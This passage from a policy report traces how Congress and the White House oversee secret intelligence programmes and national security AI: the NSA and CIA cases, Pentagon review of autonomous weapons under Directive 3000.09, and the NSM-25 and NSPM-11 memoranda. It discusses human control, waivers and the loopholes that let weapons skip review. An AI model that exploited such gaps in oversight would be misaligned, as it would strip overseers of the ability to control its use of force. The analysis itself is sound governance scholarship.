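Officials and members of Congress still disagree about how much even the informed members learned. Hayden insisted in 2009 that top members had been kept well informed, according to HuffPost's *Bush's Secret Spy Programs*. Representative Jane Harman, the former senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said Gonzales had told her in person that there were no other undisclosed intelligence activities. The Justice Department's inspector general found that Gonzales's 2007 testimony misled anyone who did not already know about the programme,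 but that he had not meant to mislead Congress.

In 2008 Congress passed a law that permitted much of this kind of surveillance under court-approved procedures. The law also required the inspectors general of the agencies involved to review the whole programme (Aftergood, 2009, *Interim IG Report on Surveillance Program Released*). They completed their classified report in 2009. The government released part of it only after The New York Times sued, according to the Department of Justice Inspector General's *DOJ OIG Announces the Release of a Partially Declassified Version*.

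The bulk collection of telephone records lasted longer. In 2006 the secret surveillance court approved it under a law that let the government obtain records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. The court accepted that nearly everyone's call records could be relevant, because investigators might need to search all of them to find a suspect's contacts. Members of Congress could read the law, but they would have had little reason to expect this interpretation from its ordinary meaning.

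The intelligence committees knew about the interpretation, and the executive offered other members a chance to read about it in secure rooms. In 2011 Wyden warned the Senate that Americans would be angry when they learned how the government was secretly interpreting the law. He could not explain further, and Congress renewed the law that week. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave the details to journalists in June 2013. Less than two months later, the House rejected by twelve votes a proposal to cut off money for collecting the phone records. In 2015 Congress ended the collection. Telephone companies kept the records, and the government had to request them with specific search terms.

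Better software can let the government do more under an old legal interpretation without any new decision by a court or Congress. In *Statement of Matthew Guariglia*, Guariglia (2026) made a version of this argument to a House subcommittee on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. He argued that many protections against surveillance depended on how much work it took to follow one person, but AI can combine scattered records into a detailed portrait of someone's life. He also warned that overclassification and overbroad protection for companies' commercial secrets keep information from Congress.

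### The CIA's interrogation programme

Between 2002 and 2009 the CIA held at least 119 people in secret detention and subjected some of them to waterboarding, sleep deprivation and other brutal treatment. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote in her foreword to its *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014) that the covert action authority President Bush approved in September 2001 did not mention coercive interrogation.

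In September 2002, about a month after its officers had started waterboarding a prisoner, the CIA briefed the leaders of the two intelligence committees. Participants later disagreed about what it had told them. Most committee members learned about the methods only in September 2006, on the day Bush publicly acknowledged the programme. Rockefeller later said briefers had rejected his questions and sometimes stopped him from consulting his staff. He felt the administration had used him so it could claim to have informed Congress.

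In February 2003, Harman responded to what she had heard by writing to the CIA's general counsel, urging the agency not to destroy its videotapes of interrogations. The CIA destroyed them in 2005. In 2008 Congress passed a bill that would have limited the agency to the interrogation methods in the Army's manual, but Bush vetoed it and the House failed to override the veto.

The Senate committee began examining the documents only after news broke in December 2007 that the tapes had been destroyed. Its staff first read thousands of cables about the two prisoners on the tapes. In March 2009 the committee voted 14 to 1 for a full review, according to Human Rights First's *Senate Report on CIA Torture* (2014). By then President Obama had already banned the methods by executive order, so the review could not stop them.

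A small group of staff spent nearly four years reading more than six million pages, including cables, emails and contracts. The CIA insisted that they work in a building it leased. The staff could not interview CIA officers because the Justice Department was investigating some of them, so they used interviews that the agency's inspector general and historians had already conducted. Critics, including the CIA and six Republican senators whose minority views Document Afterlives preserves, disputed important findings. The lack of new interviews gave them a reasonable complaint about method, but the cables were still evidence.

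The arrangement also gave the CIA control of the computers. In 2010 the agency removed about 900 documents it had already given the committee's staff. The staff later found drafts of an internal CIA review that supported some of their conclusions, and took a printed copy to the Senate. In January 2014 CIA officers searched the committee's side of the network to learn how the staff got the drafts. The agency accused the staff of possible crimes, and Feinstein accused the agency of violating the separation of powers. In July the CIA's inspector general found that five employees had improperly accessed the committee's files, and the agency's director apologised. The Justice Department declined to prosecute either side.

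In December 2014 the committee published a 500-page summary and kept the full 6,700-page report classified, Feinstein told the Senate (*Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation*, Congressional Record, 2014). She had warned that a later president could cancel Obama's limits "with the stroke of a pen". Congress put the main limits into law in 2015.

### Why some legislators had more effect

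Timing explains much of the difference between the two cases. Wyden's amendment came while DARPA was still building a prototype of TIA, so Congress could demand evidence before allowing deployment. The interrogation briefings began after CIA officers had started using the methods, so anyone who objected was asking the agency to abandon work that it believed was preventing another attack.

Legislators learned things from documents that they could not learn from briefings. A briefer chooses what to mention, whereas a cable written for a colleague may contain facts that its author never expected an overseer to see. But reading six million pages took too long to influence decisions about prisoners. Rockefeller's suspicion about the NSA in 2003 was right, but he had nobody he could ask about it. For an AI system, a committee might get further by asking early for a small set of records that its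 staff could understand.

Withholding money was the most effective way for legislators to stop a programme, though only for work that needed money from Congress. The Boland ban stopped the CIA's payments, which Congress controlled, but not donations from abroad. The TIA ban was broad enough to cover a renamed successor, but the negotiators had deliberately exempted one. A future ban on an AI system could fail in the same way if it named an office or a budget line and the agency already had the software elsewhere.

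In all four cases, the press had reported at least part of the programme before Congress imposed its strongest limits. Publicity matters partly because most members will not vote against a president over something they have never heard of. But publicity does not guarantee restraint, as the 2008 surveillance law showed, and neither does access. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had plenty of access and mostly pushed for more weapons, and Feinstein admitted that the intelligence committee often presses agencies to act quickly.

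### The successes nobody hears about

Defenders of secret oversight can reply that these cases are a biased sample because they leave out successes the public would not see. If a committee quietly persuades an agency to drop a bad idea, there is no scandal to leak. An agency may also abandon a proposal before sending it because it expects the committee to object.

A few examples have become public. In 1983 newspapers reported that the CIA had dropped a plan to overthrow the government of Suriname after the intelligence committees objected. In December 2004 Rockefeller told the Senate that he opposed an expensive secret programme in the intelligence bill, which he did not name. Reporters soon identified the programme as a stealthy spy satellite. The Senate Intelligence Committee had tried for two years to end it, but other committees had kept it going. The Director of National Intelligence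 reportedly cancelled it in 2007, though outsiders cannot tell how much the senators' opposition contributed to that decision.

The objection is right that four notorious cases cannot show how often secret oversight works, but secrecy hides failures as well as successes. If no reporter had learned about the destroyed tapes, the committee might never have read the cables, and people might believe today that Congress had been fully briefed on the interrogation programme.

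## How are autonomous weapons approved before development and before use?

Legislators had the most effect on secret programmes when they acted early, before officials had a working system to defend. The Pentagon has its own procedure for scrutinising autonomous weapons early, which requires approval before formal development and again before troops receive the weapon. Congress has no vote on either approval, but it has demanded more information about them in three successive annual defence acts.

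The Department of Defense sets the approval rules in *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version. President Trump ordered another revision in June 2026, but the 2023 text still appeared to be the latest public version in early December.

### Which weapons need senior review

Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It still counts as autonomous if an operator is watching and can call off the attack. A semi-autonomous weapon may find and rank possible targets, time the shot and steer itself to impact, but it attacks only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has chosen.

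Suppose an army puts the launcher-spotting model from the earlier example into an armed drone with two modes. In the first, which is semi-autonomous, an operator marks three launchers on a screen and the drone attacks them. In the second, the operator draws a box on a map, 10 kilometres a side, and the drone attacks any launcher it recognises there during the next 40 minutes. The second mode is autonomous because the operator has chosen a type of target, which the directive does not treat as a specific group. The drone needs senior review even if commanders rarely use the second mode.

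Semi-autonomous weapons do not need senior review. Neither do three kinds of autonomous weapon:

- Weapons that defend bases, or ships and vehicles with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, such as a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles. An operator must supervise them, and their targets must be objects, not people.
- Weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations, also with an operator's supervision and only against objects.
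- Weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against objects. The 2012 version from the Department of Defense gave some forms of electronic attack as an example.

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles was new in 2023. War on the Rocks points out that exempt weapons must still pass the tests that apply to every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon. Lawyers must still review them too.

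The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed vehicles or systems that are not weapons. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the policy, told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies already governed cyber systems and that the department saw no need to include them in the directive.

Because of these exclusions, a classified model that breaks into foreign networks on its own would not need either approval. Software that ranks buildings for a targeting officer would probably not need them either. If the Pentagon treats the software as a planning aid, it is not a weapon, and if it is part of a weapon, the weapon is semi-autonomous as long as the officer picks the building. Under the directive, an officer who accepts nearly every suggestion is still the person who selected the target.

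### What officials must see at each gate

Three senior officials must agree at each review, before development and again before use, so any one of them can block approval. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the Pentagon's head of research in the first review and its head of acquisition in the second.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
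|---|---|---|
| Who must agree | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
| Human judgment | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise it | The system, its controls and the training for it have been shown to allow it |
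| Control of attacks | The weapon will finish an attack within the intended time and area, or else stop or ask an operator; the plan for its use accounts for risks to non-targets | Operators understand the controls, can see the system's status and can switch functions on and off |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy countermeasures | Testers have assessed performance in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can correct bad behaviour quickly |
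| Failures | The design reduces their likelihood and consequences | Safeguards are in place, and so is monitoring for changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |
| AI policy | Plans to follow the Pentagon's AI ethics principles and Responsible AI strategy | The weapon's AI will be used consistently with both |

For a weapon outside the largest programmes, formal development begins only after engineers have reduced the main technical risks and completed a preliminary design review. According to War on the Rocks, the first review for approval comes after experimentation and prototyping. Reviewers may therefore be assessing a weapon that already flies, and its sponsors may already be promising it to commanders.

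The second approval, required before fielding, is harder to avoid. Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, however the Pentagon bought it, and the definition explicitly includes prototypes. Tests and exercises do not count, but a prototype that a unit takes on operations needs approval even if its managers still consider it an experiment.

A working group collects the evidence. Horowitz told Breaking Defense that its job is to "put the paper package together" for the senior officials. Its members represent the Pentagon's policy, technology, acquisition, legal, AI and testing offices and the Joint Staff. Like the system for special access programmes, this one has no reviewer from outside the Pentagon.

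The directive guards fairly well against small changes that add up to a substantially different weapon. A modified weapon needs new reviews before development and before use if changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures take it outside the original approval. Reviewers are supposed to compare it with the version they approved, not the latest update. However, the service that owns the weapon submits it for review, and the working group advises on whether a review is necessary only when a service or agency asks. Officials must at least document any decision that a weapon is exempt, so an inspector can check it.

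Neither review has a numerical threshold for approval. The space launch rules set a numerical limit on acceptable risk, but the Department of Defense asks only that developers reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The launcher model, which was wrong about two in three of the vehicles it flagged, would presumably fail, but the directive doesn't specify an error rate at which it would pass.

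Good reviews also depend on offices that supply expertise and test results, and some of them are understaffed. Reviewers must check a weapon against the Pentagon's Responsible AI strategy both before development and before use. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined the Pentagon's Responsible AI work. It found that the division in charge had filled three of its ten posts as of February and that 29 of the strategy's 64 planned actions were unfinished in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

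GAO also surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's Responsible AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The survey suggests that reviewers should ask to see the monitoring plan, but it does not show that any autonomous weapon was approved improperly, because the ten projects included surveillance and decision tools and some were at an early stage.

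### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

US policy does not require a "human in the loop", someone who approves each attack, though people often assume it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted that the 2012 directive neither banned autonomous weapons nor set such a requirement, and the 2023 version did not add one.

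The directive instead requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who reads this as requiring people to be involved in deciding how, when, where, why and whether to use the weapon, but not to control it manually. The commander of the launcher-hunting drone could meet the standard by studying the area, setting the 40-minute limit and ordering the launch, even if nobody looked at each vehicle before the drone struck it.

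Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic objects that neither version makes clear what level of judgment is appropriate. The vague wording allows that level to vary with the situation. A ship's crew may have seconds to stop a missile, so requiring someone to approve every shot could disable the defence, while a commander sending a drone over a town has time to think. But the vagueness also means that the three officials at each gate decide both what the standard demands and whether a weapon meets it.

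A Pentagon official told Bloomberg in June 2026 that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The directive requires less than that, and the Pentagon could change the practice without amending the directive.

### Waivers for urgent need

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials who conduct the senior reviews before development and before use may ask the deputy defence secretary to waive them. The deputy secretary may waive one review or both, along with the list of things the reviewers must verify. The directive does not define urgency, limit how long a waiver may last or require a review once the emergency is over.

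A waiver does not cancel the separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality, but the three senior officials would not have to look at the results before troops used the weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the waiver a significant loophole. Some exception is hard to avoid, since troops under attack from a new type of drone cannot wait a year for a countermeasure, but an emergency exception does not need to be open-ended.

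### What the Pentagon must tell Congress

Congress has tightened its information rules one year at a time. Basumallik and colleagues trace three steps:

- The defence act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Pentagon to brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, and to explain why it made the change.
- The 2025 act requires annual reports, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, including those that received a waiver.
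- Section 1061 of the 2026 act requires written notice within 30 days of each waiver. The notice must describe the weapon, give the reason for the waiver and say how long officials expect it to last. It must be unclassified, though the Pentagon may add a classified annex.

These are all notifications that Congress receives after the decision has been made. The committees hear about a new special access programme at least 30 days before it starts, but they may not hear about a waiver until 30 days after the weapon has gone into use. They could still demand test results or restrict money for the weapon if it stays in use long enough for them to act.

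Section 1061 leaves a gap for waivers that last longer than planned. Suppose the deputy secretary waives review for the launcher-hunting drone on 1 March 2027 and expects the waiver to last six months. The committees must receive notice of the waiver by 31 March. In September, the deputy secretary extends it by two years. Section 1061 does not expressly require an update, and Basumallik and colleagues warn that waivers from earlier years might not appear in the annual reports. A waiver with no end date could require only one notice, however long it lasted.

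One proposal is for Congress to require an update whenever a waiver outlasts its expected duration, and regular updates on any waiver with no end date. Congress could go further and make each waiver expire unless the Pentagon submits new test results with its renewal request. This would avoid the routine renewals that weakened the 40 Committee's reviews.

### How many weapons have officials reviewed or waived?

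The clearest public statement on the review's use dates from 2019, when a Pentagon spokesperson said that "to date, no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". Breaking Defense (2023) gave two possible explanations: either no proposed weapon had the features that trigger review, or any that did had received a waiver. The services may also have kept their designs within the exempt categories to avoid the review. In that case, the directive would have limited what they designed even though no review took place.

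When DefenseScoop (2023) asked again four years later, a spokesperson said the department could not comment on the process for any particular weapon. Neither answer gives outsiders a current number of reviews, refusals or waivers. The defence committees should know more, because the annual reports must cover approvals and waivers. Section 1061 notices are unclassified, so a committee could in principle publish them, but the law, as Basumallik and colleagues describe it, does not require anyone to.

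The Pentagon official who spoke to Bloomberg in June 2026 also said the department's AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets". If that is accurate, none of the AI weapons then in use would have needed senior approval for autonomy, though officials could have approved some for development. The statement may not remain true for long, since targeting doctrine the Pentagon approved in April says the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems".

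The number of proposals is likely to grow. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is due to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. The officials setting it up wrote that Hegseth can delegate existing powers as necessary if Congress does not pass legislation for it. Many of its drones may be exempt from review because they are semi-autonomous or unarmed. If many do need review, three busy officials will have to review many proposals quickly, and commanders will have more reason to ask for waivers.

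### Has the Pentagon revised the directive?

The June 2026 presidential memorandum on national security AI ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year thereafter, according to Crowell's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). The deadline was 3 September, but no revised version appears to have become public by early December.

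The order allows for very different outcomes. It tells the Pentagon to account for fast-changing AI and to adopt systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The law firm Crowell thought the update could radically change American policy on AI in warfare. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) favoured the smaller change of updating definitions that he thought nobody agreed on. In the week of the deadline, *Trump’s AI mandate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argued that better definitions would not be enough and that the Pentagon should build human control into the weapons.

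The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished a revision and not released it. In April it updated the unclassified targeting doctrine without telling the public. It must brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, but it does not have to inform the public. Outsiders therefore cannot be certain that the two approval stages described here are still in force exactly as written.

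### The House and Senate proposals for 2027

Some legislators want to put the directive's main rules into law because the deputy secretary can reissue it without a vote in Congress. Both chambers' drafts of the defence act for fiscal year 2027 deal with autonomous weapons, but the Senate Armed Services Committee's version is much more detailed.

The House draft would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy. The new policy would have to preserve human command responsibility and include procedures to identify who authorises, supervises and ends each use of force. These procedures would help investigators after a bad strike, when a commander, an operator and a software contractor might blame one another. The draft would leave most other choices to the Pentagon.

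The Senate committee would write the existing review process into law and add testing criteria, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Its draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but makes it more specific. Weapons would have to allow supervision, include a way to intervene or end an attack, have a fail-safe for manual control and keep records of how they selected targets. A strict reading could rule out a drone that keeps searching for targets after jamming cuts its radio link, an ability that is one of the main military reasons for wanting autonomy.

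The committee also wants an incident repository covering failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. At present, overseers can only ask about incidents they already know of. A repository would let them look for patterns, such as a model repeatedly mistaking the same kind of lorry for a launcher, before anyone is killed.

On nuclear weapons, the draft would forbid using autonomy or AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation". It would not stop AI from choosing the targets, though a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. Under the draft, a president could make the launch decision while relying on a target list that a model had produced.

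The Senate committee's draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons, so the committee is not trying to slow them down in general. The rules came largely from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, but the Republican majority accepted them into the draft's base text. The draft would also give the Pentagon's operational testing office a central role in checking the weapons, though the Pentagon proposed this year to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

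Basumallik and colleagues note that the draft does not directly address waivers, so it is unclear whether the deputy secretary could still grant them. Because a directive cannot override a statute, an emergency waiver might be illegal if the final law requires review and has no exception. The Pentagon would then probably ask Congress to add an exception. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that a detailed law should expire after one or two years, so that Congress has to correct whatever is out of date. However, the protections would lapse if a later Congress could not agree to renew them.

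In mid-November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported that the chambers still had to negotiate and pass a joint text. In early December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* still treated support in the bill for the new command as doubtful. No final text appears to have been public by then, so it was unclear whether the codified review, the incident repository or the nuclear ban would survive. Reed is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee from January, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), and could put whatever the negotiators drop into the following year's bill.

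## Which presidential rules and interagency bodies govern national security AI?

Directive 3000.09 covers only weapons. The main government-wide rules for other uses of AI, such as picking people to spy on or drafting intelligence reports, come from the president. President Biden issued detailed rules in October 2024. President Trump replaced them on 5 June 2026 with a shorter memorandum that left his officials to write much of the detail later. In October he created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that coordinates AI policy but has no announced power to approve or stop a project.

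### The 2024 memorandum and its framework

In National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), President Biden directed military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI more quickly and control its risks. The memorandum applied mainly to the government rather than to companies, according to *National Security Memorandum on AI*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies.

Most of the controls were in a companion document, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*. It banned some uses and subjected "high-impact" uses to extra scrutiny and minimum safeguards, as the privacy group EPIC explains in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

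For example, agencies could not use AI to profile or track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, such as joining a lawful protest. They also could not remove humans from steps critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

A use counted as high-impact if the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision that could seriously threaten national security, people's rights or their safety. Labelling someone a suspected terrorist was one example. Before an agency used AI in this way, it had to weigh the benefits against the risks, check the data and test the system in realistic conditions. It also had to train the system's users, make sure they could oversee it and monitor its performance after deployment.

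Each agency's chief AI officer could waive a safeguard for a particular system, but only after deciding in writing that the safeguard would increase certain risks or unacceptably impede critical operations. Agencies also had to list their high-impact uses every year and send the list to the president's national security adviser.

NSM-25 required the chief AI officers of the main national security departments and agencies to form a coordination group to make their policies more consistent. The group did not approve individual systems, so each agency applied the safeguards to its own projects, and its chief AI officer decided on exceptions. The inventory at least gave the White House a list on which to base questions.

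### What NSPM-11 orders

The Trump White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced NSM-25, cancelling it and its associated guidance immediately. It directs agencies to give their staff the most advanced models "without delay" and to buy them from several suppliers. Agencies should adapt commercial or open-source systems where they can, and build or customise their own where security or the mission requires it.

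NSPM-11 requires testing, and it defines four properties that every system should have:

- Reliability is the ability to perform as required under given conditions.
- Robustness is the ability to keep performing when conditions vary, including outside those the designers intended.
- Steerability means that people can shape the system's internal behaviour towards chosen objectives.
- Controllability means that people can monitor what the system does and correct it.

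The missile-launcher model from the earlier example might be reliable on summer footage but not robust enough for snow. NSPM-11 sets no required error rate and leaves the test methods to the Pentagon, the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence.

The memorandum forbids agencies to use AI for censorship, ideological bias, or unauthorised or unlawful surveillance, and requires them to respect civil liberties and privacy law. Unlawful surveillance was already prohibited, so the practical effect depends on who interprets the law. In a joint assessment for the Council on Foreign Relations, Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, and Horowitz ask whether the AI company, the executive, the courts or Congress should decide what is lawful, and find that the memorandum does not settle the question (*What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*).

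The memorandum places responsibility in the chain of command, so commanders, directors and agency heads must answer for how their organisations use AI. It also requires that suppliers be unable to disable or materially change a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. That condition is meant to protect military operations, but it could also help an investigator, because an agency that has to approve each material change should have a record of what changed and who approved it.

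Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Nguyen and others connect this rule to the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic. An agency head may grant an exception for up to a year and must report it to two White House advisers within 30 days.

The deadlines below follow from the memorandum's date, 5 June.

| Due | What officials had to produce | Who was responsible |
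|---|---|---|
| 3 September | An update to Directive 3000.09 | The defence secretary |
| 3 September | A policy for governing AI in national security systems, with reporting requirements | The Committee on National Security Systems and the budget director |
| 3 September | A classified annex on sensitive issues | The memorandum does not name an author |
| 3 September | A plan for secure computing, including an AI test range | The president's science adviser and the budget director |
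| 3 October | Faster purchasing of models from several suppliers | The defence secretary, the Director of National Intelligence and other agency heads |
| 3 October | A joint strategy for managing AI risks, with basic security practices | The Director of National Intelligence, the defence secretary and the NSA's director |
| 3 October | Standard methods for testing national security AI | The defence secretary, through the NSA's director, and the Director of National Intelligence |

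Other tasks due on 3 October included a training curriculum, shared exchanges of data and models, partnerships with companies to protect models from theft, and first steps towards a reserve of outside experts.

It is largely unclear which of these deadlines officials met. The revised Directive 3000.09 had not appeared publicly by early December, but most of the other documents could exist without outsiders knowing. A classified annex would remain secret even if the White House finished it on time. Officials had to send the risk strategy and the test methods to White House offices for review before publication, so they could have submitted both by 3 October without publishing either. A congressional committee could find out by asking for each document and the date an official signed it.

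### What interagency review remains

The Committee on National Security Systems has the most important job on the list, because its policy will determine what agencies must record and report. National security systems are, broadly, the government computer systems used for intelligence, military command and weapons. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) re-established the committee to coordinate the defence of those systems against cyberattack. A National Security Council staff member chairs it. The defence secretary and the Director of National Intelligence are represented by their chief information officers, and the budget director is also a member.

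Chief information officers know how to secure networks, but deciding whether an agency should use a model to choose surveillance targets requires knowledge of privacy law and of how analysts behave when a computer gives them a ranked list. NSPM-11 requires the committee to consult the heads of relevant intelligence agencies, whose staff may know about both subjects, but it does not mention the agencies' civil liberties officers.

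White House officials will also review the joint risk strategy and the test methods, and agencies must review their own guidance every year. These reviews cover general rules. NSPM-11's public text does not require any interagency body to review AI systems one by one, the way the 40 Committee reviewed some covert operations. It also doesn't mention reports to Congress, so any such reports would have to rely on the statutes described earlier.

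### One surveillance model under both memoranda

Suppose an intelligence agency has lawfully collected travel, payment and telephone records on 50,000 people who may have had contact with a foreign spy network. A model ranks the people by how suspicious their records look. Analysts open files on the top 200 and recommend surveillance for some of these people.

The 2024 framework prohibited tracking people based "solely" on their exercise of rights. It would have banned a model that ranked people only by the protests they attended, but probably not one that used protests as one of thirty factors. An agency could have kept a troubling factor in a model by adding ordinary ones.

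The agency would next have had to decide whether this was a high-impact use. It might have argued that the ranking is not a principal basis for the decision, since an analyst reads each file and makes the recommendation. That argument would have been weak, because the model determined which 200 of the 50,000 people the analysts considered.

| | NSM-25 and its framework, if the use was high-impact | NSPM-11's public text |
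|---|---|---|
| Approval | The agency must meet the minimum safeguards, and its chief AI officer must approve any exception | The agency head answers for lawful use; the text creates no special approval for high-impact uses |
| Records | An assessment of risks and benefits, test results, an inventory entry and any waiver | Testing is compulsory, but later policy decides which other records the agency must keep |
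| Reports | The yearly inventory goes to the national security adviser | The text requires no report on this use; later policy is to set reporting requirements |

The difference would matter to an inspector general who examined the model a year later. Under the framework, she could ask for the risk assessment and the inventory entry, and if either was missing, the agency would have broken a rule. Under NSPM-11, she would first need to see the new governance policy. Without that policy, she could ask whether anyone had tested the model, but she would have few specific duties to judge the answer against.

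Neither memorandum changed surveillance law. If one of the 200 people was an American in Chicago, the agency would normally still need a court order to tap her phone. But the court would see only the requests the agency chose to send. It would not see the people the model had wrongly left out, and it might not learn that a model had produced the list.

### Did the old rules slow agencies down?

The White House says NSM-25 slowed AI adoption. *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), its fact sheet, says the memorandum "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates" and left the armed forces too dependent on single suppliers. NSPM-11 adds that America's competitors are adopting military AI with little regard for human oversight or civil liberties. On this view, delay is dangerous because troops may have to fight without a tool their enemies already have.

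Neither White House document names a system that NSM-25 delayed or estimates how long its reviews took, though the written assessments and extra tests plausibly took time. The fact sheet also reports that in May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to deploy their technology on its classified networks. NSM-25 was still formally in force then, so it did not prevent large-scale adoption. The agreements might have come sooner without it, or officials might already have stopped applying parts of it, but the fact sheet does not give enough detail to tell.

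In *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, Rocco praised the change on behalf of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, citing the updated military policies and the plans to hire technical experts. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described a decisive shift in priority from cautious governance to speed.

EPIC argues that the shift removed necessary protections. It says NSPM-11 promises to respect rights but gives agencies little information on how to do so and has nothing equivalent to the old framework. EPIC also objects that the memorandum refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", although constitutional protections also cover noncitizens in the United States. If one of the 200 people in the example were a German with permanent residence in Chicago, she would keep her legal rights despite that wording,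 but a manager who used the memorandum as a checklist might forget to protect them.

Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 weapons directive, sees more continuity than change between the two presidents' memoranda. Both call for faster adoption and hold people responsible for what AI does. Their stated aims are similar, as Horowitz points out, but EPIC is right that the new one omits the list of banned uses and the detailed safeguards.

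The cancelled requirements could return in another form. Under NSPM-11, the new governance policy should, where appropriate, be as consistent as possible with M-25-21, the budget office's 2025 rules for AI in civilian government. Those rules also define high-impact uses and require risk assessments, testing and human oversight. If the committee copied them closely, the surveillance model might again need most of the records it needed under Biden. If the committee decided they were mostly inappropriate for intelligence work, EPIC's criticism would be much stronger. Trump cancelled the old rules before their replacement was ready, so even if officials met the deadline, agencies would have up to 90 days with only their existing internal rules and NSPM-11's general principles.

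Horowitz worries most about whether people will trust this White House to carry out its own policy. Commanders can be held accountable only if someone is willing to investigate them, and an administration that sees few limits on its power may not be.

### Testing frontier models for hacking ability

On 2 June, three days before NSPM-11, Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. It provides for a voluntary framework to assess the cyber capabilities of frontier models, such as whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. The order covers this under "Secure Frontier Model Deployment" and sets a first deadline of 60 days, which fell on 1 August. Other parts deal with defence, including finding software flaws, confirming that they are real and distributing fixes. The order also tells the government to hire more cybersecurity specialists and look for grant money for AI tools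 that detect flaws.

Biden's approach to testing frontier models was voluntary too. According to Nguyen, it relied on the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency, while NSPM-11 brings testing inside the national security agencies and makes it part of their contracts with suppliers. An agency can refuse to buy a model that fails a contractual test. A company can decline a voluntary assessment, and the results alone don't give officials the power to keep a model off the market.

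Even a thorough assessment may reveal little about what a classified version can do. Suppose a company's model breaks into two of ten practice networks. An intelligence agency then connects the model to its secret library of intrusion tools, and the new system breaks into eight. The first result was correct only for the model without those tools. To assess the new system, somebody would have to repeat the test on the agency's own network after the agency added its tools.

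### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, a few days after AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on policing their own technology. "Super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI in general. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the force, which reports to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

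The group Clayton chairs has three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Officials from the NSA and the health department are also members, according to *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, an article by the broadcaster N1 that relays Politico's account of the charter. Former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Sacks, Trump's previous AI adviser, are outside advisers. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* also lists Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth and Vice President JD Vance as members.

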